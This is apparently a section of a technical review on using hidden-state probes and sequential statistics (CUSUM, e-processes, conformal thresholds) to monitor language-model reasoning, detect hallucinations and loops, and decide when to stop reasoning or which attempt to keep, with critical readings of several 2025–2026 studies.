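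A low early AUROC for correctness can therefore have two causes. The outcome may still be open, in which case no probe can do well until the model has written more. Or the model may have already settled on an answer, but the probe can't predict from the hidden states whether that answer is right. A better probe might help in the second case, but only if the hidden states contain information about the model's error. The AUROC alone does not distinguish the two cases, but sampling repeatedly from the same prefix would.

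### Whether difficulty explains the early signal

Question difficulty could explain much of the early signal for correctness, since it is already present in the prompt, as Bulut's rebuilt probe showed. It is much less of a concern when a probe predicts the answer itself, because knowing that a question is hard does not reveal whether the model will choose A or C. Difficulty does affect how early a probe can read the answer, as the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond shows.

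The early correctness results of Vilas and colleagues don't rule out problem difficulty as the source of the signal. With five attempts per problem, at most about 0.5% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace on GPQA, and about 5% on AIME, come from the same problem. Their AUROC above 0.6 at 4,000 tokens therefore almost entirely reflects comparisons between traces from different problems.

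The same problem applies to Sun and colleagues' early figures, which come from one trace per question. Furuya and Tanimura averaged their results over five runs, but each run apparently had one trace per question, so the AUROCs for the first quarter also mix the question's difficulty with the quality of the attempt. This may be why so much of StALT's advantage appears so early.

The increase along the trace is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because the question does not change as the model writes. Sun and colleagues' rise from 0.63 to 0.83 must reflect something that becomes readable during the solution. This could be the quality of the reasoning, a better estimate of difficulty as the solution reveals that a problem is harder than it looked, or the answer itself appearing in the last step. The graph scores of Zhong and colleagues are more convincing on this point. Right and wrong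 attempts started with equal scores, so the later gap did not come from a difference that the probes could already detect in the prompt. Longer proofs could still make the score rise more slowly, and ruling that out would require comparing several attempts at the same puzzle.

The best evidence of an early signal about the attempt itself is still Kirin's result on logic puzzles, where the probe seemed mainly to detect attempts that were about to rush to a wrong answer. Early commitment may be a warning sign on questions that need reasoning, even though it is harmless on questions the model can answer from memory. A monitor could estimate how much reasoning a question needs, measure how soon the model settles on an answer, and flag unusually early answers to hard questions for checking.

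## How should a live alarm be judged?

To act on any of these early signals, a controller has to check a score repeatedly as the trace grows and decide each time whether it is high enough to raise an alarm. AUROC is a poor measure of how well this works, because it does not depend on the threshold or the timing of the alarm. A live monitor should rarely interrupt reasoning that is going well, and when something goes wrong, it should raise the alarm before the model writes much more text.

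### Repeated checks

Suppose a monitor checks a sound trace 20 times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the monitor checks every token, even a 1% false-alarm rate per token gives a 70% chance of at least one false alarm over a 120-token response, and near certainty over a 5,000-token reasoning trace.

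One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each check. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% over 20 independent checks, the Šidák correction limits the false-alarm rate of each check to 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. To keep the overall chance at 1% over 120 tokens, the rate per token must be about 0.008%.

Real checks are not independent, because neighboring tokens have similar hidden states and smoothed scores share most of their inputs. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one is usually lower than these figures suggest. The correction is then stricter than necessary, so the monitor misses more real problems. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for guarantees that remain valid under such dependence and repeated use. A simpler approach is to run the monitor over many complete, sound traces and count how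 many trigger at least one alarm.

### Equal AUROC, different timing

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, here 4,096, in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each hidden-state probe, they chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the healthy validation responses raised any alarm. They then compared each probe's first alarm on new responses with the token where the loop began. The table gives results for linear probes that leave the model unchanged and, for comparison, for alarms placed at random under the same 5% limit.

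| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUROCs are almost identical, but on Mistral the typical alarm came too late to prevent the loop. A rule that flags only the last token of responses hitting the length limit also had an AUROC of 0.999 on all three models, although it can never give advance warning. Every loop in this study runs to the limit, so length alone identifies nearly all of them afterwards.

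AUROC was also a poor guide to choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by how many of the 256 tokens before a loop they flagged. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the agreement between this ranking and one based on validation AUROC was only 0.33. Ranking the probes by the same warning measure on validation data raised the agreement to 0.94.

These warnings are less reliable than the table suggests. For Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly be detecting length. On prompts from sources outside the training data, a smaller share of first alarms came before the loop, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

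### Quickest change detection

Statisticians developed the theory of quickest change detection for problems such as quality control, where a process goes wrong at an unknown moment and an inspector wants to know soon. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies it to the moment when a model starts to make unsupported claims. The theory uses four quantities:

- The *onset*, θ, is the first token of the problem. Readings before θ follow one probability distribution, P₀, and readings from θ onwards follow another, P₁.
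- The *stopping time*, τ, is the token at which the alarm sounds. The decision has to be prefix-measurable.
- The *average run length to false alarm* is the mean number of tokens before an alarm when nothing is wrong. A run length of 100 corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate per token.
- The *expected detection delay* is the average of τ − θ, with early alarms counted as zero.

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each reading X(t), it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is under P₁ than under P₀, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

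S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[P₁(X(t)) / P₀(X(t))])

The alarm sounds when S(t) reaches a threshold h. Suppose a probe flags 10% of readings while the reasoning is sound and 60% after an error. A flag then adds log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, and a reading without a flag subtracts 0.81, since log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. With natural logarithms, a threshold of log 100, or about 4.6, gives an average run length of roughly 100 readings. In this example, the error occurs at reading 5:

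| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| S | 0 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.96 | 3.75 | 2.94 | 4.73 |

The stray flag at reading 2 has almost no effect by reading 4, while the cluster after the error sets off the alarm at reading 8, a delay of three readings. CUSUM has an advantage over the recursive filter in *AERIC*, which discounts old scores at a fixed rate, because in CUSUM evidence of a problem fades only when new readings suggest there is no problem.

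Lorden's lower bound, from 1971, limits how fast any detector can be. If the average run length to false alarm is at least γ, then for large γ

expected delay ≥ log γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two regimes, the average amount that a reading after the onset adds to the sum. In the example, D = 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75, so the bound for a run length of 100 is 4.6/0.75, or about six readings. The run in the table was faster than that because three of its first four readings after the error were flags.

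The bound grows only with the logarithm of γ. Raising the run length to 10,000, which makes false alarms 100 times rarer, doubles the minimum delay to about 12 readings. A strict limit on false alarms therefore adds little delay if each reading is informative, but a great deal if D is close to zero. The bound assumes that readings are independent within each regime and that the change lasts. It does not show whether a particular monitor comes close to the minimum.

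### How close a detector came

Itkin tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The test set had 2,700 responses, 943 of them with at least one such passage. The detectors read 33 numbers per token, which included text statistics, the model's output probabilities, and scores for whether one piece of text supports another. None of these came from hidden states. The estimated divergence was about 3.5, which for a run length of 100 gives a minimum delay of log 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The actual detectors were much slower:

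| Detector, at a run length of 100 | Average delay on onsets caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent networks had delays of 11 to 13 tokens. An unsupported passage lasted about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm typically came as the passage was ending.

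The averages also leave out the onsets that a detector missed, and the fastest detector caught the fewest. Itkin therefore reports a second figure that counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response. By this measure, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector caught under a third of onsets. This matches the table except for the nonlinear per-token score, which caught 40%.

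The limit on false alarms was loose for responses of this length, although Itkin attributes the misses to a tight one. With about 120 tokens per response, a run length of 100 means an average of 1.2 false alarms per clean response. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, so premature alarms probably account for some of the low catch rate. This would explain why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught more onsets as the limit became stricter, from 19% at a run length of 50 to 24% at 100 and 32% at 200.

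Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from a better score for each token. Of the 19-token difference between the linear detector and the recurrent network with CUSUM, the nonlinear score accounts for about 13 and the cumulative sum for 4.5. The recurrent network's score used only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of information per token, and rescaling the score's confidence does not change this. By the same formula, 0.78 units would give a delay of 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining gap, from 5.9 to 11.5, to the short time in which detection happens. The formula is exact only over long runs, and the detector catches onsets well within the 22 or so tokens over which its scores stay correlated. The standard correction for correlated scores predicts far too long a delay, about 126 tokens. The 1.3-token minimum is a rough estimate, and it is probably too low because the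 33 numbers are correlated from token to token.

For a hidden-state monitor, this suggests improving the probe before the alarm rule. Itkin lists internal-state probes as one possible source of sharper readings but does not test them.

### Bounding false alarms by betting

CUSUM needs a model of what readings look like after something has gone wrong. An e-process limits false alarms without one, using a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, at each check, that the signal will rise. The gambler must choose the fraction λ(t) to stake before seeing the reading φ(t), which lies between −1 and 1:

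E(t) = E(t−1) × (1 + λ(t) · φ(t))

If the readings average zero or less, given everything seen so far, the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.1, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 10, and in a fair game the chance of this is at most 10%, however long the gambler plays. A gambler who always stakes half their wealth and wins fully each time gets there in six bets, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. The bound covers the whole trace, so repeated checking does not weaken it, and the readings don't have to be independent.

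*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses this method to decide when to end a trace. After each paragraph, the controller prompts the model for a trial answer. In the version that worked best over most token budgets, the signal measures how many times in a row the same answer has appeared, up to eight. One gambler bets that the signal is above its own slow-moving average. If its wealth reaches the threshold, the controller accepts the current answer. The other gambler bets that the signal is falling, and if its wealth reaches the threshold, the controller gives up on the question. The method needs no calibration data. At half the usual number of tokens, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best of the calibrated rules and 73% for full-length reasoning.

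Lee and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to a rise in the signal, not to the correctness of the answer. Among traces that would have ended in the right answer, the controller stopped 36% on a wrong one with α = 0.1 and 19% with α = 0.01, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step where the error rate matters.

The guarantee also assumes that the signal has no upward trend, but repeated answers naturally push it up as the model settles. For this case, Lee and colleagues give a looser bound, which is α multiplied by a constant that they measured for each combination. The constant for accepting an answer ranged from 158 to 1,118. Even with α = 0.01, this bound is above 1 in every case, so it gives no guarantee.

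E-processes can also be slow to react to a problem that starts late. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is a running sum like CUSUM's, but with no floor at zero. If a gambler keeps betting through a long stretch of sound reasoning and the wealth falls to 0.01, reaching 10 takes 18 straight wins, rather than the six needed at the start. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor that restores the floor. Ville's inequality then no longer applies, so the false-alarm rate must be measured.

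### Bounding false alarms from past traces

Conformal stopping takes its threshold from earlier traces. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use it to stop a model reasoning about a question with missing information. Their score, which they check every 250 tokens, is the density of phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the text so far. To set the threshold, they collect traces on well-posed questions and record the highest score each trace reaches.

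Suppose there are 99 such traces and the limit on false stops is 5%. The threshold is then the 95th smallest of the 99 maximums. If the new trace comes from the same source as the others, its maximum is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. Five of these ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false stop is at most 5%. Checking a trace repeatedly doesn't raise this chance, because the threshold is based on each trace's maximum.

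Any score, including a hidden-state probe's reading, can replace the phrase count, and De Negri and colleagues use nearly the same threshold rule. But the guarantee covers only false stops on well-posed questions, not how many ill-posed ones the monitor catches. It is also an average over all questions, so a 5% rate overall could mean almost no false stops on easy questions and many on hard ones. Finally, it requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping old and new traces would not change the probabilities.

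Xie and colleagues deliberately broke the exchangeability condition by setting thresholds on GSM8K and testing on other mathematics questions. They also tested an existing hidden-state probe, with a threshold based on its highest score in each calibration trace. The table gives the false-stop rates for two 14-billion-parameter models.

| Well-posed test questions | DeepSeek: probe | DeepSeek: phrases | Qwen3: probe | Qwen3: phrases |
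|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (includes GSM8K problems) | 3% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| UMWP (word problems) | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| MiP (52 questions) | 31% | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| MMLU mathematics | 31% | 3% | 41% | 6% |

The probe's threshold held on the first two sets and failed badly on the others, where the traces were much longer. Longer traces are checked more times, so their maximum score is more likely to be high, which may explain part of the failure. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe also relied on a mixture of signals specific to its training questions. The probe caught more ill-posed questions on MiP and MMLU than the phrase count did, but much of this could come from stopping more often in general.

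Xie and colleagues also tested a rule that compares the phrases' frequency with their usual rate, using the Šidák correction for multiple checks. The rule rarely stopped reasoning on well-posed problems, but they describe its theory as an approximation because the checks are not independent.

### When does a reasoning error begin?

An alarm's delay can be measured only if the problem has an identifiable starting point. For a repetition loop or an unsupported passage, annotators can usually mark the first token. A reasoning error has at least two plausible starting points, the first wrong step and the point after which the model can no longer recover. If the model makes a mistake and later fixes it, an alarm at the mistake is correct by the first definition and false by the second. The first definition is right for a controller that triggers corrections, and the second for one that discards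 attempts.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses the second definition. The researchers restarted the model several times from points along each failed trace and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They placed the failure at the first point from which this share stayed at or below 10%. For example, if eight restarts from each of six successive points produced 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 right answers, the failure would be at the fifth point, because the model could still recover at the fourth. At the third point, a monitor could have detected that the chance of success was low, but not that it would rise again.

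The length rule in this study guesses that the failure lies at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. At the 4B scale, a probe trained to find the failure in finished traces did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, even when a guess within two steps counted as correct and each step was at least 400 tokens long. The average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the failure occurs. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point.

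Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use the first definition. They average the hidden states within each step and train a network to find the first wrong step. On PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, the network picked the right step 93% of the time. On ProcessBench, it was right 34% of the time, while a baseline that used only the entropy of the output was right 46% of the time. The network reads the trace in both directions, so its score for an early step depends on later steps, and Alvarez and Baheri describe it as post-hoc. Their accuracy measure also counts a prediction one step late as just as wrong as one 20 steps late.

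A network trained to detect wrong steps in one language model had an AUROC of about 0.94 on that model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. A threshold from one model would therefore be useless on another.

Using a projection built from labeled steps, they also found that the hidden states at a first error differed clearly from those of correct steps, while the states after it partly returned to the normal range. Itkin cites a similar result for hallucinations, where the first token of an unsupported passage was much easier to detect than the rest. If reasoning errors behave this way, CUSUM's assumption of a lasting change would be wrong. The sum would rise at the error and then fall while the reasoning was still wrong, so a monitor that didn't catch the error quickly might miss it.

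Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, ran hidden-state probes during generation to flag invented names, dates and citations. The controller halts at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.87 with a linear probe and 0.90 with a version that also adjusts the model's weights. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the better version caught 72% of the invented entities in long answers.

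That 10% false-alarm rate applies to each entity, so the chance of a false alarm again grows with repeated checks. A response with 20 genuine names and dates would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In a test on short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues found that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

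They report no detection delay, which is reasonable for a name that lasts only a few tokens. Alvarez and Baheri do not report it either, and the omission matters more for reasoning errors, because the model may build on a mistake for thousands of tokens. Researchers could measure the delay using the sentence-by-sentence labels of Lu and colleagues. They could set a threshold at which 5% of sound traces ever raise an alarm, then count the tokens between the first incorrect sentence and the alarm. For a missed error, they would count all the remaining tokens in the trace.

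## Can hidden states tell a model when to stop, or which attempt to keep?

Stopping a trace early or choosing between attempts requires less information from a signal than finding an error does. The controller does not change the existing text, so it does not need to know where a mistake is or how to fix it. Researchers can also test stopping rules by replaying stored traces. If hidden states can guide any live decision, these should be the easiest ones.

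### Stopping at a confident answer

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* uses a probe to estimate the probability that each intermediate answer is right. Its early-exit rule stops the reasoning at the first answer whose estimate exceeds a threshold and returns that answer. Suppose a trace proposes 12, then 14, then 14 again, and the probe's estimates are 0.30, 0.87 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 stops the trace at the second answer, and a threshold of 0.9 stops it at the third.

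The researchers replayed this rule on MATH traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With full reasoning, the model solved 88.6% of the problems. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. They also tested a fixed rule that stopped every trace after the same number of intermediate answers. Its accuracy was about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens.

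The traces clearly contain waste that a simple probe can remove, but the fixed rule is a weak baseline. It allows the same number of answers for easy and hard problems, so even a probe that detected only difficulty would probably beat it. The thresholds were also chosen from a curve computed on the test problems. Since the probe was well calibrated on MATH, a threshold chosen in advance might have done almost as well there.

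They also trained a probe on the hidden states to predict, before the model had finished an intermediate answer, whether that answer would be right. Its accuracy was 79% at the answer itself, about 74% just before it, and 65% a tenth of the way into the passage leading up to it. A controller could use these early predictions to decide whether a line of thought is worth finishing.

The earliest a model can stop is before it starts reasoning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) placed a ready-made dummy thought after each question, applied the same type of probe there, and skipped the reasoning if the probe's confidence was high enough. The table shows the tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models.

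| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6% saved, −1.3 | 9% saved, −1.2 | 24% saved, +6.7 | 25% saved, −2.1 |
| 7B | 17% saved, −0.7 | 4% saved, −0.8 | 27% saved, +6.7 | 3% saved, −0.5 |
| 32B | 4% saved, +0.2 | 1% saved, +0.2 | none saved, 0.0 | 6% saved, +3.1 |

The gains on AIME amount to one or two problems. Elsewhere the savings are mostly small, and no setting stands out as reliably good. Two methods that use the model's output probabilities were similarly uneven. Tan and colleagues conclude that methods based on internal information generally do better than asking the model how confident it is, but are unstable.

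Savings were smallest for the 32B model, partly because skipping the reasoning did little to shorten its output. On AIME, the output even got longer. The model wrote 13,933 tokens on average when made to skip the reasoning on every problem, compared with 11,155 when it reasoned normally. It presumably did its reasoning in the answer instead.

### Stopping when the final answer first appears

The classifier in *TERMINATOR* predicts whether the model has already produced the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. This is an easier target than correctness. Stopping at a wrong answer does not reduce accuracy if the model would have given the same answer anyway, and the training labels do not require an answer key.

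The labels require the finished trace. The developers had a second language model extract the final answer from each training trace and find the first place where the reasoning derives it. Tokens before that place get the label 0, and later tokens get 1. The classifier is a copy of the model's last layer with a small output layer on top, trained further on these labels. During use, it reads only the prefix.

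For Qwen3-8B, the developers started with about 110,000 traces on mathematics, science and coding, and kept the three quarters in which the second model could locate the answer. The discarded traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the kept ones. The classifier's data therefore included fewer of the long, repetitive traces in which early stopping would save the most.

The developers report average cuts of 14 to 55% in reasoning length across four models and four benchmarks. In 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, no rival method they tested gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length. The median difference between the predicted and labeled stopping points was seven tokens. When they trained the classifier on one kind of data and tested it on another, it often stopped later, in one case leaving 96% of the reasoning in place, so unfamiliar data mainly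 reduced the savings.

### An audit of ten stopping methods

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the same method. The paper compares ten stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, coding, and factual accuracy. Two of the methods, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, use hidden states. Thought Calibration applies linear probes to the hidden states of reasoning steps. The other eight methods use the model's text or output probabilities, for example by checking whether successive trial answers agree.

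For each question, they generated one full trace of up to 32,000 tokens and replayed it to every method, giving each only the prefix up to the current point. When a method stopped the trace, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and had the model write its answer. They counted every token the model generated, including trial answers.

They also computed a reference that they call an oracle. It looks at the answers the model gives after several fixed amounts of reasoning, and picks the shortest amount that leads to a right answer. No real method can do this, because it requires the answer key. Their score for each method, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), is the product of two numbers:

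- G is how far the method's accuracy gets from answering without reasoning (0) to the oracle (1).
- E is the oracle's token count divided by the method's, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly without reasoning and 86% with the oracle, and a stopping method reaches 72%. Then G = (72 − 30)/(86 − 30) = 0.75. If the method uses three times as many tokens as the oracle, E is 1/3 and TITE is 0.25. A method that does worse than answering without reasoning scores 0.

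The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. EntroCut, which uses the entropy of the model's output, was one of the better methods.

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Oracle | TERMINATOR | Thought Calibration | EntroCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 30.2 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 77.3 |
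| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 57.2 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 55.3 | 70.9 |

Both hidden-state methods lost a great deal of accuracy on every model, and their token savings did not make up for it. In two cases they did worse than no reasoning at all. The phrase-counting rule of Xie and colleagues, also among the ten, is a useful baseline. It looks for signs that a question can't be answered, so it rarely stopped these traces, and its TITE (0.15 to 0.40, depending on the model) is roughly that of full reasoning. TERMINATOR scored below this rule on all five models and Thought Calibration on four. EntroCut scored above it on all five, though only by 0.001 on Gemma.

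The hidden-state methods did better where trial answers take a lot of computation or don't help. Thought Calibration had the best score of any method (0.468) on coding problems with Gemma. Its accuracy there was 38.7%, compared with 41.5% for full reasoning. It also had the best scores on the factuality questions for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, although its score for Qwen3.5-4B was only 0.044.

### Why the developers and the audit disagree

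A classifier that typically stops within seven tokens of the right place seems unlikely to bring accuracy below that of no reasoning, so the two groups probably tested rather different classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain TERMINATOR for their models and used only mathematics problems, whereas its developers also used science and coding.

Narrower training data does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the developers' own test, it mostly made the classifier stop too late, but in the audit the classifier mainly failed by stopping too early. The labels also differed. Nguyen and colleagues labeled the nearest position where they found the model could validly exit, while the developers labeled the first actual derivation of the answer. A model can sometimes guess an answer before deriving it, so the audit's labels may have trained the classifier to stop too soon.

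The audit is therefore better evidence of how easily these methods go wrong when new users apply them than of how well they can work. That still matters to anyone planning to use such a method, because every new model needs its own classifier, and the developers do not expect a classifier to transfer between model families without further training.

### How much better than full reasoning could stopping be?

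The oracle beat full reasoning by 6 to 11 points on the benchmarks in the table. Nguyen and colleagues see this as the potential benefit of using computation adaptively, but part of the gain is luck, because the oracle counts a question as solved if any of several answers is right. For a yes-or-no question, three independent coin flips include a right answer 87.5% of the time. On the factuality benchmarks, one of which consists of yes-or-no questions, the oracle raised R1-Qwen3-8B from 54% to 73%, although the model got 49% without any reasoning.

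Stopping early can make a model more accurate only if further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. When one method exited with a right answer, Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers from other methods that exited later on the same trace. These later answers were wrong 1.6% to 5.2% of the time on MATH-500, depending on the model, and 6% to 19% of the time on GPQA Diamond. The rate reached 21% for R1-Qwen3-8B on one of the factuality benchmarks.

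These figures overstate the damage. If a model had a constant 90% chance of answering correctly at every exit, 10% of the later answers would be wrong even though the extra reasoning had changed nothing. A second test corrects for this. It samples eight answers at each randomly chosen exit, measures the average drop in accuracy from earlier to later exits, and subtracts the drop that sampling noise alone would produce if accuracy never truly declined. The remaining drop was 1.2 percentage points on average, and 3.6 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

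Reversals therefore do occur, but their average effect is small. A stopping rule has to allow for the possibility that a model that is wrong now was right earlier, or that one that is right now will later become wrong. Because the effect is small, most of the benefit of stopping early has to come from saving tokens, with only a little from better answers.

### What happens after a forced stop

A stopping method relies on the model answering once the controller ends its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for signs of continued reasoning, such as a new opening marker for reasoning or words like "wait" and "hmm". In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly half of the earliest exits showed such signs, and the rate stayed high for much of the trace. The rate peaked at about 20% in Gemma, and gpt-oss-20b almost never continued reasoning. The word search is crude, since some of its words, such as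 "actually", can appear in an ordinary answer.

Continued reasoning uses some of the tokens that stopping early was meant to save. It may also have lowered accuracy in the audit, which cut off answers at 2,048 tokens. But it can't explain the poor results on gpt-oss-20b, where TERMINATOR scored 45%, compared with 82% for full reasoning.

Stopping early can also leave a right answer without support. The researchers had a DeepSeek model rate, from 10 to 100, how well the remaining reasoning justified the answer. On GPQA Diamond, right answers from gpt-oss-20b averaged 85 with full reasoning. Stopping with EntroCut lowered this average by 16 points, and stopping with TERMINATOR lowered it by 60. This may not matter to a user who only needs the answer. It matters more when a person or another program checks the reasoning, because a correct guess has no derivation to check.

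The audit's token counts assume that reusing stored computations takes no time or energy, so they do not show how much of either a method saves. The random-exit test used only a sample of the questions, because a single trace can require up to 512 answers. The eight methods that do not use hidden states mostly ran with default settings, which may suit some models better than others.

### Keeping one attempt out of several

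Vilas and colleagues used their Latent-Trajectory signals in two ways to choose between attempts at the same problem. One method accepts the first finished attempt whose score passes a threshold, or takes a majority vote if none of the five attempts passes. Compared with always voting over five attempts, this method used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.64 percentage points.

This rule works in real time only between attempts, so it can prevent another attempt but cannot shorten the current one. Because it scores finished attempts, it can also use Aligned Change.

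The second rule acts during generation. At 2,000 tokens, a small classifier uses Net Change and Cumulative Change to pick which of five parallel attempts to finish. Vilas and colleagues report that this saved 61% of the tokens and raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points, again compared with a five-way vote, though the nine individual results in the paper average 2.5 points. They do not say which traces they used to train the classifier. If it was tested on those same traces, it would look better than it is.

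Vilas and colleagues do not report the obvious baseline of keeping one attempt at random. Generating only one attempt uses 80% fewer tokens than the five-way vote and needs no signal. The second rule uses an extra 4 × 2,000 tokens on attempts that it discards. If a full attempt averages 8,400 tokens, the rule uses 8,400 + 8,000 = 16,400 tokens and the five-way vote uses 42,000, which gives the reported saving of 61%. The rule still uses almost twice as many tokens as a single attempt, so the signal has to improve accuracy to be worth using.

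A majority vote may be hardly better than a single attempt, so beating one does not establish that hidden states can tell a model which attempt to keep. Suppose a model solves half of its problems with a probability of 0.8 per attempt and the other half with a probability of 0.3, and its wrong answers always agree with each other. A single attempt is right 55.0% of the time overall. A five-way vote is right on 94.2% of the first group and 16.3% of the second, or 55.3% overall, because voting makes the model more reliable on problems it usually solves and less reliable on those it usually fails.

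One result for the first rule suggests that something like this happened. With Net Change and the DeepSeek model on AIME, the controller used only 1.22 attempts per problem on average, so it must have kept the first attempt on at least 78% of the problems. Its accuracy was still 5.2 points above the five-way vote. Selection can't explain much of this advantage, because the rule accepted the first attempt so often.

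The AIME results are also imprecise, because the benchmark has only 30 problems. In the second experiment, the three models gained two, one and one problems on AIME. In the first, Qwen3 gained 9 to 14 points on AIME, depending on the signal, which was about half of the total gain across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The other eight combinations gained about 1.3 points on average. Picking the shortest of Qwen3's five attempts at each AIME problem also gained 10 points.

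The first experiment also seems to compare different sets of problems. The majority-vote accuracies on AIME correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 (17, 24 and 21), but the accuracies for the signals fit the average of three test sets of 21 problems, which is what remains after the researchers set aside 30% for choosing thresholds. The choice of test problems would typically shift such an average by about three points, which is too little to explain Qwen3's gain but enough to explain most of the others. The nine problems set aside were also too few to calibrate a threshold properly, and the procedure uses the median score instead when there are fewer than 15 wrong answers.

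The five-way vote doesn't always need all five answers. If the first three agree, the other two cannot change the result, so stopping there uses 40% fewer tokens. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* extends this idea to a stopping rule that tracks only the two most frequent answers and reaches similar accuracy with fewer samples. This method needs no hidden states, and it would be a fairer baseline for the first rule than a vote that always uses all five answers.

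Vilas and colleagues could calculate the missing baseline from the five attempts they already have for each problem, because the expected accuracy of a random pick is the share of all attempts that are right. If their classifier clearly beat that baseline on problems it was not trained on, that would be good evidence that hidden states at 2,000 tokens distinguish better attempts from worse ones at the same problem. The pooled AUROCs do not show this.

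### Agreement between runs of an agent

When several attempts have already converged, hidden states could also show whether further attempts are worth making. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies this in agents, programs in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. Mehta and Datta were concerned that an agent may settle on one reading of the evidence early and never revise it.

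One study ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions often require combining several documents. It took the hidden state of the last token at the fourth step of each run. For each question, it then averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of runs. A high average means the runs have reached similar internal states. The study compared this average with how much the finished runs differed in length.

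Runs with more similar hidden states went on to vary less, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was also negative in two other models, and much stronger (−0.83) on a second benchmark, StrategyQA. But three further results limit what a controller could do with this:

- The similarity of the documents that the runs had retrieved predicted the variation better (−0.63). Once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing detectable.
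- The correlation came entirely from the easy questions. On the hard ones it was −0.02.
- Similarity did not separate right from wrong. It averaged 0.90 on questions that the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

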